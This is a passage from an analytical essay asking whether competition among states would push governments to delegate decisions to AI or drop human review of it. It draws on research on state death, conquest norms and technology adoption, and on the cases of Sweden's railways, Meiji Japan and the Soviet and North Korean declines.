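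World-society theory offers another explanation. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologist John Meyer and three colleagues illustrated it by imagining the discovery of an unknown society on a remote island. They expected the island to soon acquire a government with the usual ministries. Other states would recognise it, the UN would admit it, and experts would arrive to measure its economy and advise on its schools. All of this would follow from shared ideas about what a proper country has, whether or not the institutions suited an island of that size.

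Governments adopt the forms to look legitimate, so their practice often departs from them, which Meyer and his colleagues call decoupling. A country may have a modern school curriculum on paper and few trained teachers. Something similar could happen with AI if consultants and international bodies came to treat automated ministries as a mark of a modern state. Governments might then announce such ministries even if no rival had gained from delegating to AI. Many might leave their officials in charge, so a count of announcements would overstate how much they had delegated.

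Under the theory, either delegation or human review of important decisions could become part of what the world expects of a proper state. Which one spreads would depend largely on the governments, professions and organisations that other countries treat as models, and less on which arrangement performs better.

### Recognition as a form of selection

Deaths were much more common among societies that the leading powers did not accept as states. The sociologist David Strang counted 263 unrecognised polities that colonial powers took over. That is more than five times the 50 conquered states in Sharman's count, which does not include these polities.

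Many conquered polities are missing from counts of state deaths partly because of how scholars define a state. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War project, a large collection of data on conflict. For the years before 1920, it requires a state to have hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Fazal revised the list for *State Death*, but any list that depends on recognition will leave out many of the polities most exposed to conquest. The recorded death rate of states is therefore low partly because the most vulnerable polities were never counted as states.

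Fazal describes a hierarchy of diplomatic recognition. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial agreements with Britain or France were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers kept consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab, which many Indian rulers took as recognition, but it never opened diplomatic missions there. The lack of a mission often preceded invasion.

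This looks like selection, because polities differed in how closely their laws and diplomacy resembled European ones, the resemblance affected their chances of recognition, and recognised states survived more often. Japan and Siam both rewrote their legal codes partly to persuade Western governments to treat them as equals. The colonial powers judged which states qualified for recognition and also did most of the conquering, so they selected for states they found acceptable.

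The causation may also run the other way, since a power that already intends to annex a country has good reason not to open an embassy there. In that case the missing embassy was a result of the threat, and a ruler who had obtained one might have fallen anyway. The Indian cases fit either explanation. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes the common view that respect for territorial integrity began after 1945 and examines how nineteenth-century empires practised non-conquest.

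Since 1945, recognition has done more to preserve the states that already have it than to sort states by their institutions. It protects small states whether they are run well or badly. Somalia kept its UN seat through two decades without an effective central government. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991 and has held elections, but it has hardly any recognition. Fazal cites work by Boaz Atzili on how fixed borders relieve weak governments of the need to defend themselves. Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself in Zaire partly because he did not need a strong army to protect its borders.

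It is unclear how much of this protection comes from recognition. If a norm against conquest protects recognised states, the decline in deaths after 1945 should be clearest among them. But the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) in Lemke's book finds that in the developing world, deaths became less likely for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states. The usual finding of a decline among sovereign states disappears when the developed world is left out, which suggests that it depends heavily on Europe, where many states died in the world wars and few died in the peace that followed. Nuclear weapons and American alliances are plausible reasons for that peace, as well as the norm.

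### Conquest of parts of states

Conquest continues even where the target state survives. Dan Altman compiled a fuller list of attempts to take territory and, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), found that attempts to take parts of states had remained far more common than earlier studies had indicated. Before 1945 attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. These attackers now tend to choose places with few people and no garrison.

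These seizures affect few people. The Economist estimates that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1% of the world's population changed rulers through conquest. Over a recent 40-year period, the total was under 100,000 people, or about 0.001%, making the rate per decade thousands of times lower. The estimate excludes Ukraine, where Russia has seized land where millions of people lived.

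Altman and Fazal disagree about what restrains conquest. Fazal attributes much of the restraint to the norm against conquest, with help from nuclear weapons, the memory of the Second World War, and trade that gives countries access to resources they once had to seize. Altman thinks states are mainly avoiding war. If they respected borders as such, seizures of small undefended places should have declined too, and they have not. The disagreement matters for forecasts about AI. If AI let a state take a border district so quickly and with so few casualties that the victim would not fight for it, Altman's account predicts more such seizures, while a strong norm would discourage them even when they carried little risk of war.

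Small seizures of territory are a poor mechanism for selecting successful states, because a general's ambition can lead a country into a war that does not show which form of government works best. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the value of the land and the ethnicity of its people largely do not explain these seizures. States often take land to be seen taking it, and Altman and Lee trace many attempts to officers seeking to advance their careers. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory* (2026), draws on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Dickey Center, miscalculated seizures of this kind have started many of the wars since 1945.

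In its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia tried to take control of an entire recognised state, which nobody had attempted since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Fazal notes that an American-led coalition drove Iraq out, but no coalition fought Russia, which is far stronger and has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can therefore make elimination more likely for other states, because they also protect a conqueror from those who might rescue its victim. Even so, Ukraine remained independent in December 2026, after nearly five years of war against a much larger country.

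### The norm against conquest in 2025 and 2026

In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal called the norm against conquest a crumbling pillar of the international order and warned that other powers would be more tempted to violate it if Russia kept part of Ukraine, particularly if other states recognised the transfer. In 2022, Fazal had argued that a limited violation that other states accepted might do more damage in the long run than a major one they rejected.

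Recognition has since become a central issue in the negotiations. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN said that peace would require Ukraine to recognise the territories Russia had seized, according to 24 Канал's *Россия выдвинула Украине новый ультиматум по поводу прекращения войны* (2026). In November, YAC News' *Trump, Putin and Xi meet without Ukraine in Shenzhen* (2026) described an American draft that would recognise Russia's hold on eastern Ukraine. YAC News is a small outlet, and the document was only a draft. But Fried (2026), in *Chasing Yalta*, also thought that the United States appeared to be opening the way to dividing Europe into spheres of influence.

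Fazal credits the United States with much of the enforcement of the norm. *State Death* warned in 2007 that violent deaths might become common again if American power or preferences changed. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see such a change in President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims. A Carnegie Endowment workshop (2025) discussed what might replace the prohibition on force if it collapsed. The prohibition remains law. Discussing the threat over Greenland, a law professor quoted in WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* called the rule against seizing another state's land foundational.

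By Fazal's definition, a state can die without losing any land. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured President Maduro, and the United States announced that it would "run" Venezuela until a new government took office, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. Venezuela would have died by this definition if the United States had formally taken control of its foreign policy.

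Replacing a government has long been an alternative to annexing a country. The Soviet Union replaced Hungary's government in 1956, and Vietnam replaced Cambodia's after invading in 1978. A state without nuclear protection that refused to delegate might therefore keep its borders but lose the government that refused. Its people would then have lost the choice that the state's survival was supposed to protect.

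### Weaker selection or other channels

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Alexander Wendt interpreted the decline in state deaths as a weakening of natural selection. He distinguished natural selection, which requires states to die, from cultural selection, which works through imitation and social learning. Once states accept one another's right to exist, he argued, so few die that natural selection explains little about them.

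The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly on the blog Overcoming Bias that selection among cultures has weakened. The modern world merged hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into one, which left little variety to select from. Peace and wealth also mean that "cultures hardly ever die anymore". Activists keep changing cultures for reasons that have little to do with helping those cultures last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and expects it to make cultures less adaptive. The main selection pressure left is differential fertility, which takes centuries to work because groups such as the Amish have to outgrow everyone else.

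Hanson's argument does not favour delegation when applied to states. If selection is weak, a state can survive whether it wrongly keeps humans in control or wrongly gives control away. Delegation could spread as a fashion among governments, with no competitive process to remove those that came to regret it.

On Overcoming Bias, one of Hanson's readers doubted that the Amish would keep growing at the same rate for centuries. Hanson replied that the projection was deliberately naive but still more likely than any other specific scenario. Another reader pointed out that ideas spread between people without waiting for births. This is true of states, which have copied one another's ministries and school systems much faster than their populations have replaced one another. The reader's own example, that slavery went out of fashion with few deaths, is a poor one, since abolition in the United States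 took a civil war and Britain used its navy against the slave trade.

The other view is that selection now works through wealth, allies and imitation. Another of Hanson's posts, *Culture-Oriented History*, gives this view some support by counting growth in resources and eager emulation as forms of direct selection, alongside life and death. Neither resource growth nor emulation requires differences in fertility. If one country's population grows a percentage point faster than another's, the ratio of their populations doubles in about 70 years. With the worked model's gap of three percentage points in economic growth, the ratio of the two economies doubles in only 24 years.

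Wendt would probably call much of this cultural selection, so the disagreement is partly about words. The remaining question is whether these other channels still reward the practices that make a state more powerful. The low death rate is compatible with both views. Zaire under Mobutu kept its borders while its economy decayed, which is consistent with weaker selection. But it also lost whatever influence it had as an example to others, which is consistent with selection through influence. To distinguish the two views, we need evidence from states that began with a lot of influence and could lose it.

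## Rivalry and the adoption of new technology since 1820

Competition could change what states do even if none were eliminated, because governments that fear falling behind may copy their rivals. In the broadest test of this idea, *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty physical technologies between 1820 and 2008, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and computers. They sought to explain why adoption speeds up in many countries at once and later slows down, not why one country is ahead of another.

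Most countries get almost all their new technology from abroad, so a lack of inventors seldom holds them back. More often, people at home who stand to lose from a new technology obstruct it. Established industries lobby for import restrictions, monopolies or safety rules that newcomers cannot meet, and governments often agree. Milner and Solstad argue that governments are less likely to agree when they face danger from abroad.

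In their formal model, firms reward the government for holding a technology back and consumers reward it for letting the technology in. The government may then face a dispute with another state of random strength. If the two are very unequal, the weaker one backs down, and slightly better technology would have made no difference. If they are nearly equal, it might decide the outcome. Pressure to adopt therefore depends on

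τ = p/γ

where p is the chance of a dispute and γ measures how widely strength varies among states. When γ is small, a state is more likely to face a near equal, so its government gains more from adopting.

### Concentration of power and the pace of adoption

To measure how evenly the world's power was spread, Milner and Solstad took each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. They combined the shares into a standard index:

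concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the strength. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period. The study measured adoption by the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or telephones. It stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to give it up, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones did not appear to be falling behind.

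Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in average adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the faster rate, the number of telephones per person doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16. The study found smaller differences for comparable changes in democracy, civil war or war between states.

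The study has more than 80,000 observations, but all countries share the same concentration figure in any one year, so there are only 188 separate values, and they change slowly. When Milner and Solstad used one observation per year, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the world's pace of adoption. However, shipping costs also fell and schooling improved slowly over these two centuries, and either change could have produced some of the same pattern.

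It is also uncertain how well concentration measures rivalry. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* shows that years of low concentration had more wars and militarised disputes, but concentration accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the proportion of states that entered a dispute. Part of the link between low concentration and conflict may reflect how many states existed in a given year rather than how dangerous the world was for each of them.

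A Granger test can help show whether concentration or adoption changed first, by checking whether the past of one series improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Concentration over the previous one to four years helped to predict adoption, but adoption did not significantly help to predict concentration. (In one version, with three years of history and no controls, the reverse relationship only just missed the weakest usual threshold for statistical significance.) The test rules out some explanations in which new technology changed the distribution of power first, but a third factor could still have caused both.

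The response also seems to be gradual. When the calculation includes the previous year's pace of adoption, the effect of concentration within a single year shrinks to about a fifth of the original estimate. If concentration stayed low for many years, the effect would grow to roughly the size of that estimate.

### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad illustrate the argument with Sweden. By 1853, its parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had also failed. Opponents pointed to the money lost on an earlier canal and warned that trains would spread cholera, while large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position.

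The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a few weeks before Sweden's parliament met. Swedish politicians worried about the war's indirect consequences, though they did not at first expect an attack, since the fighting was more than a thousand miles away. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment in railways, which Johan August Gripenstedt, later the minister of finance, compared to fortifications. The government put a colonel in charge of building the main lines, and by the early 1870s railway construction took almost 15% of its revenue.

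The military use of railways was already well known by then, so a new discovery cannot explain why Sweden's politicians changed their minds. The war probably does, but it is less clear that falling concentration does. The concentration index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by the study's estimate would raise adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The politicians were reacting to a war they had read about in the newspapers, and a state could react in the same way to a frightening event in a highly concentrated world.

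### Nuclear-armed states after 1945

The competitive-displacement argument depends on this effect holding among states that cannot conquer one another. Milner and Solstad do not test whether it does. They report no separate estimates for the years after 1945 or for states with nuclear weapons. For each estimate they do report, the table gives the extra adoption associated with the same 0.04 fall in concentration.

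| Sample | Extra adoption, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| All countries and technologies, 1820–2008 | 1.3 |
| 1900–2000 only | 1.1 |
| Minor powers only | 1.4 |
| Major powers only | 1.1 |
| Without televisions and cash machines | 1.6 |
| Without transport other than railways | 1.9 |
| Without communications | 0.8 |
| After 1945 only | not tested |
| Nuclear-armed states only | not tested |

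The estimate for major powers comes closest, but it mixes Austria-Hungary before 1918 with the United States in the 2000s. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.9 points.

During the Cold War, adoption was about 1.8 points a year slower than the other variables would predict, which may be a sign of weaker pressure in the nuclear age. Nuclear protection might be the reason, but so might trade barriers between the two blocs, or the ease with which two dominant powers can agree to withhold a technology from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear technology, and leading states could attempt it with AI.

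Milner and Solstad argue that fear of attack or coercion drives the effect, partly because the effect grows by about a fifth when they leave out televisions and cash machines, which have little use in a conflict. But it grows by nearly twice as much when they leave out transport other than railways, a group that should include ships, trucks and aircraft. If military usefulness were the main reason for adoption, leaving out that group should have made the effect smaller.

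Their theory does not depend on conquest, however. Disputes in the model can end in a negotiated settlement, and the pressure on a state depends on the probability of a challenge multiplied by how much the state would lose if defeated. Nuclear protection reduces the loss from the worst defeat but does not eliminate it, so the theory predicts that protected states face weaker pressure, but not how much weaker.

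### Japan from 1853 to 1873

Japan is the best-known case of a state that adopted foreign technology under threat. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry anchored four American warships near Edo, now Tokyo, the seat of the shogun's government. For two centuries Japan had allowed foreign trade only with the Dutch and the Chinese. In *Letters from U.S. President Millard Fillmore*, Fillmore and Perry asked for trade, coal and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and made no claim to territory. Fillmore proposed suspending the old laws for five or ten years as an experiment, after which Japan could restore them. Perry wrote that he was ready to return in the spring with a much larger force. He came back with six ships and more than 100 guns, and the shogun's government signed a treaty in March 1854.

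The shogun's advisers disagreed about what the danger was. Visualizing Cultures' *Observations on coastal defense* is a translation of a memorial written in August 1853 by Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior member of the shogun's family, who wanted to refuse the American demands. His ten reasons began with the loss of national prestige and included the return of Christianity, the waste of good metal on foreign cloth, and the risk that the great lords would stop obeying a government that looked weak. He also thought foreigners used trade to gain a foothold, as they had in China before the Opium War.

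Ii Naosuke, another powerful lord, thought that the old laws could no longer keep the country safe. In *Ii Naosuke to Bakufu, 1 October 1853*, he feared that foreigners would seize outlying islands as bases, since Japan had no warships to drive them off. He proposed that Japan trade abroad, build steamships, and train a navy on vessels that would pass for merchant ships. Once Japan was strong enough, he thought, it could shut foreigners out again.

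In 1868 Japanese reformers overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name, and in 1871 they abolished the feudal domains. In a speech in San Francisco that December, printed in *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources*, the vice-minister of public works, Itō Hirobumi, said that Japan had adopted Western military, naval, scientific and educational institutions. Railways were under construction, and nearly a thousand miles of telegraph would be ready within months. Itō had studied American public finance the year before, and the government was already using some of what he had learned.

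Itō was travelling with the Iwakura Mission, a group of senior ministers whom the emperor had sent to America and Europe. The *Explanatory Column* of JACAR, Japan's archive of Asian historical records, lists the mission's motives as diplomacy, seeing foreign countries at first hand, and revising the "unequal treaties", which limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and exempted Westerners from its courts. In his letter to foreign rulers, the emperor asked for "the footing of equality with the civilized nations" and promised to study their institutions and adopt the most suitable.

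The treaty powers refused to give up their legal privileges in Japan. According to *Life and Letters of Joseph Hardy Neesima*, they would not leave justice to a country that had no civil code or jury trials and whose criminal procedure was still cruel. Japan therefore had a reason to rewrite its laws even if nobody invaded, so its legal reforms were a case of inducement as much as emulation.

Japan's leaders still feared losing independence. In 1873 the government split over a plan to invade Korea, and the ministers who had been abroad defeated the plan, according to the National Diet Library's *OKUBO Toshimichi's Opinion on Constitutional Government*. One of them, Ōkubo Toshimichi, argued in *Ōkubo Toshimichi's Opinion Against Korean Expedition, October 21, 1873* that Japan depended on Britain for its foreign loans. If war made Japan poor, he wrote, Britain would use the debt as a pretext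 to interfere, and he urged his colleagues to study how India had become a colony. He also feared that Russia would profit from the fighting, and that Britain and France might send armies under the existing treaties if Japan seemed unstable.

Annexation was a real fear, but Ōkubo expected it to be the last step in a sequence that began with debt, disorder or a bad treaty. He was arguing against a war, so he had good reason to make the foreign danger sound serious. *The Korean Crisis of 1873 and Early Meiji Foreign Policy* (2011) describes the quarrel as mainly a domestic struggle over how radical the new regime would be and who would control it. It also finds that Japan's leaders cared as much about securing their frontier in East Asia as about equal treaties.

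A nuclear deterrent would have kept out Perry's ships and the armies Ōkubo feared, but Japan would still have had to pay its debts and persuade foreigners to trust its courts. Without Perry, though, there might have been no unequal treaties to revise, so the threat of force helped cause even the reforms that Japan undertook for status. The case shows that a government afraid for its independence can remake itself within twenty years, but not how far a government would go if it feared only for its rank.

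### How general-purpose technologies shift power

Great powers have also overtaken one another through economic growth, without a war between them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains such shifts by the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses across the whole economy and depend on many other inventions for much of their value. According to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a summary of Ding's book of that name, he credits the country that gets the technology into ordinary use most widely, while older accounts credit the country that invents first and dominates a few leading industries. The book covers Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, how America and Germany overtook Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to America in the third.

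In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding said that the book is about how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He does not offer his argument as a complete theory of great powers.

Electricity shows why wide use takes so long. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) note that a factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work. In American manufacturing, electric motors rose from under 5% of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55% in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first industrial dynamos. German factories installed motors at a similar rate but used them less efficiently and stayed less productive than American ones. This difference would not have shown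 up in a count of motors, which is close to what Milner and Solstad measured.

American manufacturers who rebuilt their plants around electric motors wanted to make goods more cheaply, and the increase in America's share of world power was a by-product. In the worked model, the selection term was positive because the country that adopted more grew faster, whether or not rivalry between states caused the adoption.

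Rivalry for standing operates when a country that is losing ground tries to catch up, and it seems to have worked slowly. Britain took about half a century to copy German chemical research, as the history of synthetic dyes showed. By contrast, Sweden's parliament changed course soon after war broke out, and Japan rebuilt most of its institutions in under two decades. Three cases are weak evidence, and a research system is harder to copy than a railway, but they suggest that governments respond less to lost market share alone than to the prospect of foreign troops. Lost market share is much of what a state with nuclear protection has to fear.

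### Whether states learn what works

Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted technologies, not whether they were better off afterwards, so this evidence does not show that states adopt the right things. Sharman's objection to Waltz's version of imitation, that states rarely get the clear and timely feedback that learning requires, therefore still stands.

However, the objection is weak for many physical technologies. Railways cut Swedish freight rates by more than half and journey times by about nine-tenths. Any merchant could see that they worked, even without a war to test them. A government that bought railways out of fear of Russia got something useful even if it had misjudged the threat.

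The military uses of electricity were much harder to judge. Ding and Dafoe recount that in 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Fiske had done more than almost anyone to electrify the US Navy. The Russo-Japanese War began that year, and Russian operators jammed Japanese battleships' signals. Within fifteen years, by one assessment, radio intelligence had become the most important factor in defeating German submarines. Popular magazines had meanwhile predicted electric death rays, which were never developed.

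The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers disliked it because they expected, correctly, that it would reduce their authority by letting people on shore give orders to captains who had previously commanded their ships independently. Submarines, a much narrower invention, showed their military value within about a decade. Feedback thus seems slowest for technologies like AI, whose value depends on reorganising everything around them. However, AI might shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganising itself.

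People can draw opposite lessons from even a clear event. After Perry's first visit, Nariaki concluded that Japan had to refuse trade to survive, while Ii concluded that it had to accept it. Both were intelligent and had access to much the same information.

Japan's later record is more encouraging. Itō told his hosts that his country meant to adopt the advantages of more advanced nations while "avoiding the errors" in their history, and the Iwakura Mission visited several countries to study them. Ōkubo learned from India's fate without Japan having to share it. Deliberate study can partly replace the elimination that Sharman thinks learning needs, if another country has already made the mistake and the consequences are visible.

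### Removing human review

Milner and Solstad covered machines but not management practices, education or ideas, so their estimates do not apply directly to a practice such as removing human review of AI decisions, though the mechanism they describe probably does. Officials who check an AI system's decisions have a vested interest in keeping the checks, since their jobs depend on them, but they are also the people most likely to know where the system fails. A threat from abroad weakens resistance whether it is based on self-interest or on knowledge of a fault. It helped Sweden's government overrule landowners who wanted to protect their influence, and it could as easily help a government overrule engineers who had found a fault in an AI system.

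The savings from removing review would appear at once, in faster decisions and lower salaries, but the costs might not. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing review saves 1% of national output a year but brings a 1-in-50 chance each year of a failure costing 60% of a year's output. The expected cost is 1.2% a year, so the practice loses money on average. But if two leading states removed review and a third watched them for ten years, there would be about a two-in-three chance that it saw no failure, assuming that failures in the two states are independent. A careful observer would then probably conclude that removing review saves money. If the leading states relied on the same AI models, failures might also strike them all together, after every other state had copied them.

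Competition could lead more states to copy a practice before its harms are known. Milner and Solstad found that countries respond more strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power is less concentrated among states. A neighbour's adoption of railways was decent evidence of their value because the benefits appeared quickly. When a practice's harms appear late, adoption mostly shows that the neighbour expects to gain. If other governments then copy that neighbour, their adoption adds little evidence.

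The record since 1820 gives some support to premise 3 of the competitive-displacement argument, that states which fare badly disappear or change their ways. Governments under pressure seem to change faster, at least in the machines they buy. But premise 1 requires the inference that if states adopt a practice, it gives them an advantage. The same evidence weakens this inference, because a harmful practice could spread in the same way as a useful one.

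Much then depends on whether a government can reverse its decision. A country can close a railway that loses money. Fillmore offered Japan a trial of foreign trade for five or ten years, and Ii accepted trade partly because he expected to end it later. By 1871 Japan had a new government, a new army and foreign debts, which made a return to seclusion impractical, although no treaty had permanently ruled out changes in that direction. Delegation is hard to undo, so a state that discovered its drawbacks decades later could not act on what it had learned.

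## The Soviet Union and North Korea, two nuclear states that fell behind

Milner and Solstad did not examine nuclear-armed states separately, so their results don't show what a state does when it falls behind but can't be conquered. The Soviet Union and North Korea have both been in that position long enough to study. The Soviet Union gave up its allies and much of its political system in the late 1980s and broke up in 1991. North Korea has kept its ruling family and its system while becoming one of the poorest countries in Asia. Both fell behind largely because their economies were badly run, not because of AI, but premises 2 and 3 of the competitive-displacement argument ought to hold for any lasting disadvantage.

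### Soviet decline in figures

The Soviet economy had been catching up with the American economy since the Second World War, but it began to lose ground in the mid-1970s. The CIA estimated that Soviet output grew by about 5% a year in the late 1960s, 3% in the early 1970s and 2% in the decade before 1985. The American economy grew by roughly 3% a year over the 1970s and 1980s. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Soviet output at 43% of America's in 1973 and 34% in 1990.

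This decline was slow compared with the one in the worked model. Soviet growth trailed American growth by an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year, less than half the gap between A and B, and the Soviet share of the two countries' combined output fell only from 30% to 26%. At that pace, the Soviet economy would have fallen to a sixth the size of the American one in the 2040s. These figures may overstate Soviet output, because planners counted goods that nobody wanted, but in 1985 the Soviet Union still had one of the largest economies in the world.

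The decline hurt more because the Soviet Union was trying to match the richer United States in arms. The CIA estimated that Soviet military spending was 15 to 17% of output in the mid-1980s, and some estimates were higher. The United States spent about 6%. A country whose economy is 40% the size of its rival's has to spend 15% of its output to match the rival's 6%, so the Soviet burden follows almost directly from the difference in size.

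The Soviet Union also spent money supporting its allies. It sold oil to Eastern Europe below the world price and accepted in return machinery that would have been hard to sell elsewhere, so the subsidy grew when oil prices rose after 1973. A RAND study led by the economist Charles Wolf estimated that the total cost of the Soviet empire, including aid to Cuba and Vietnam, rose from roughly 1% of Soviet output in 1971 to between 2% and 3% in 1980. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and about 15,000 of them died there over the next nine years.

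Such contests may be typical of nuclear powers. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Nuclear protection may therefore have shifted much of the Cold War to third countries, where each side funded clients and the richer side could do so for longer.

### Why Soviet leaders retreated

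Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. Within four years the Soviet Union had agreed with the United States to scrap medium-range land-based missiles, announced a cut of 500,000 troops and left Afghanistan. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and Soviet troops did not intervene. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO in July 1990. Two months later West Germany, which had none, promised 12 billion marks towards the departure of Soviet troops, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion.

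Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressure did much more to cause this retreat than scholars had thought. Besides slow growth and the cost of empire, they stress that from the 1970s Western and Japanese companies spread production across borders and shared the cost of research, above all in advanced technology. The Soviet bloc took little part in this, so it had to develop such technology at its own expense.

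Gorbachev's circle called its foreign policy "new thinking", and many scholars treat those ideas as the cause of the retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the ideas arose from the Soviet Union's material decline and so cannot explain the retreat independently of it. A leadership with more money might have ignored advisers who proposed the same ideas.

Events before Gorbachev give this account some support. In December 1981 the Politburo, the party's top committee, discussed whether to send troops into Poland, where the trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and not a new thinker, opposed intervention even if Solidarity won, and warned his colleagues about Western sanctions. Brooks and Wohlforth have since specified that the consensus they describe covered only political leaders, who agreed on a smaller army and a cheaper empire.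 Whether the officers agreed is more controversial, though the American general William Odom thought they did.

Robert English, who studied the reformers around Gorbachev, answered that their ideas had been developing since the 1950s, through foreign books and travel and in research institutes where people could speak fairly freely. On this view, the economic slowdown gave the reformers an opening to pursue a programme based on ideas they already held. Another leader in 1985 might have cut some subsidies, tightened discipline in factories and gone on much as before. The historian Stephen Kotkin likewise thought the Soviet system could have survived for a good while longer if its leaders had not tried to reform it.

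China also had nuclear weapons and was far poorer than the West. Its leaders began to open the economy in 1978 but sent the army against protesters in June 1989, a few months before Gorbachev let the Berlin Wall fall. Falling behind seems to push leaders towards change, but the Chinese and Soviet governments made very different changes, and only the Soviet government lost power.

Wohlforth objects to treating these explanations as rivals. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, a reply to the historian Mark Kramer, Wohlforth calls the contrast between ideology and power too crude for the questions in dispute. Later work also combines the two. *Before and After the Fall*, edited by Monteiro and Bartel, has a chapter by Bartel on global finance and the search for new thinking, followed by one on Gorbachev's own new thinking.

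The slow decline since the 1970s explains the breakup much less well than it explains the retreat. In March 1991 about 70% of Ukrainian voters supported a renewed union of Soviet republics. In December, after hardliners had failed to seize power in Moscow, over 90% voted for independence. Soviet output fell steeply in 1991, which may have turned some voters against the union, but it was already falling in March, when most still supported it. The political scientist Mark Beissinger has shown how nationalist protest spread from one republic to another, as each success persuaded people elsewhere that independence was possible. Protesters could succeed because Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and was reluctant to use force on a large scale.

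### Whether nuclear protection slowed the retreat or made it safe

Stalin had built a belt of allied states in Eastern Europe to prevent another invasion like Germany's in 1941, which began a war that killed some 27 million Soviet people. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had around 40,000 nuclear warheads, so its leaders could give up the belt without exposing Moscow to a ground attack. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argued in 1991 that nuclear weapons had made the retreat acceptable for this reason. The argument is persuasive about 1989, because it is hard to imagine a Soviet leader without a nuclear deterrent consenting to a united Germany in NATO.

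Nuclear weapons made it safe for the Soviet Union to retreat, but they did not cause the retreat, since the country had been just as safe in 1975, when it was still expanding its commitments in Africa. Nuclear protection may even have delayed the retreat. Tsarist Russia reformed after military defeats. Losing the Crimean War helped persuade Alexander II to free the serfs in 1861, and losing to Japan forced Nicholas II to concede an elected parliament in 1905. After about 1960, nuclear weapons protected the Soviet heartland from any comparable defeat, so the leadership changed very little during nearly a decade of visible stagnation.

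Nuclear weapons did nothing to hold the Soviet Union together, because no leader could threaten Vilnius or Kyiv with them. The state still had roughly 30,000 when it broke up. Russia kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and eventually all the warheads, but only about half the population. The definition of elimination used here includes breakup, so the Soviet Union counts as eliminated even though it had not lost a war to the United States.

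The Soviet case therefore supports premise 3 more strongly than one might expect of a state that nobody could conquer, since the country first changed its practices and then disappeared. By 1990, a year before the breakup, it had lost only a few points of relative output, so differential influence, as the worked model describes it, had hardly begun. Most of the damage came from what leaders and citizens concluded about the decline and from the government's response.

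### How far North Korea has fallen behind

The Soviet breakup badly damaged North Korea's economy because Moscow stopped trading with it on generous terms. The economy shrank for most of the 1990s, and a famine in the middle of the decade killed hundreds of thousands of people. North Korea had already been falling behind South Korea for a generation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Northern Growth Rate Continues to Decline*, the South's income per head overtook the North's in the mid to late 1960s, and North Korean output per head grew by only 1.0% a year between 1961 and 1988.

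North Korea's economy has improved a little recently. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) gives the latest estimates from the Bank of Korea, the South's central bank. The North's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025 and has passed its level of 2017, when the United Nations tightened sanctions. Its national income was still only 1.8% of the South's, and its income per head was 3.6% of the South's.

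These figures are rough. Jones points out in *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* that North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, and some specialists consider the Bank of Korea's estimates too optimistic. NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* explains that the bank values the North's output at South Korean prices, which makes comparisons over time less certain. But no reasonable correction would close the income gap between the two Koreas. Jones reports that the South's income per head was 22 times the North's in 2016 and 29 times in 2024.

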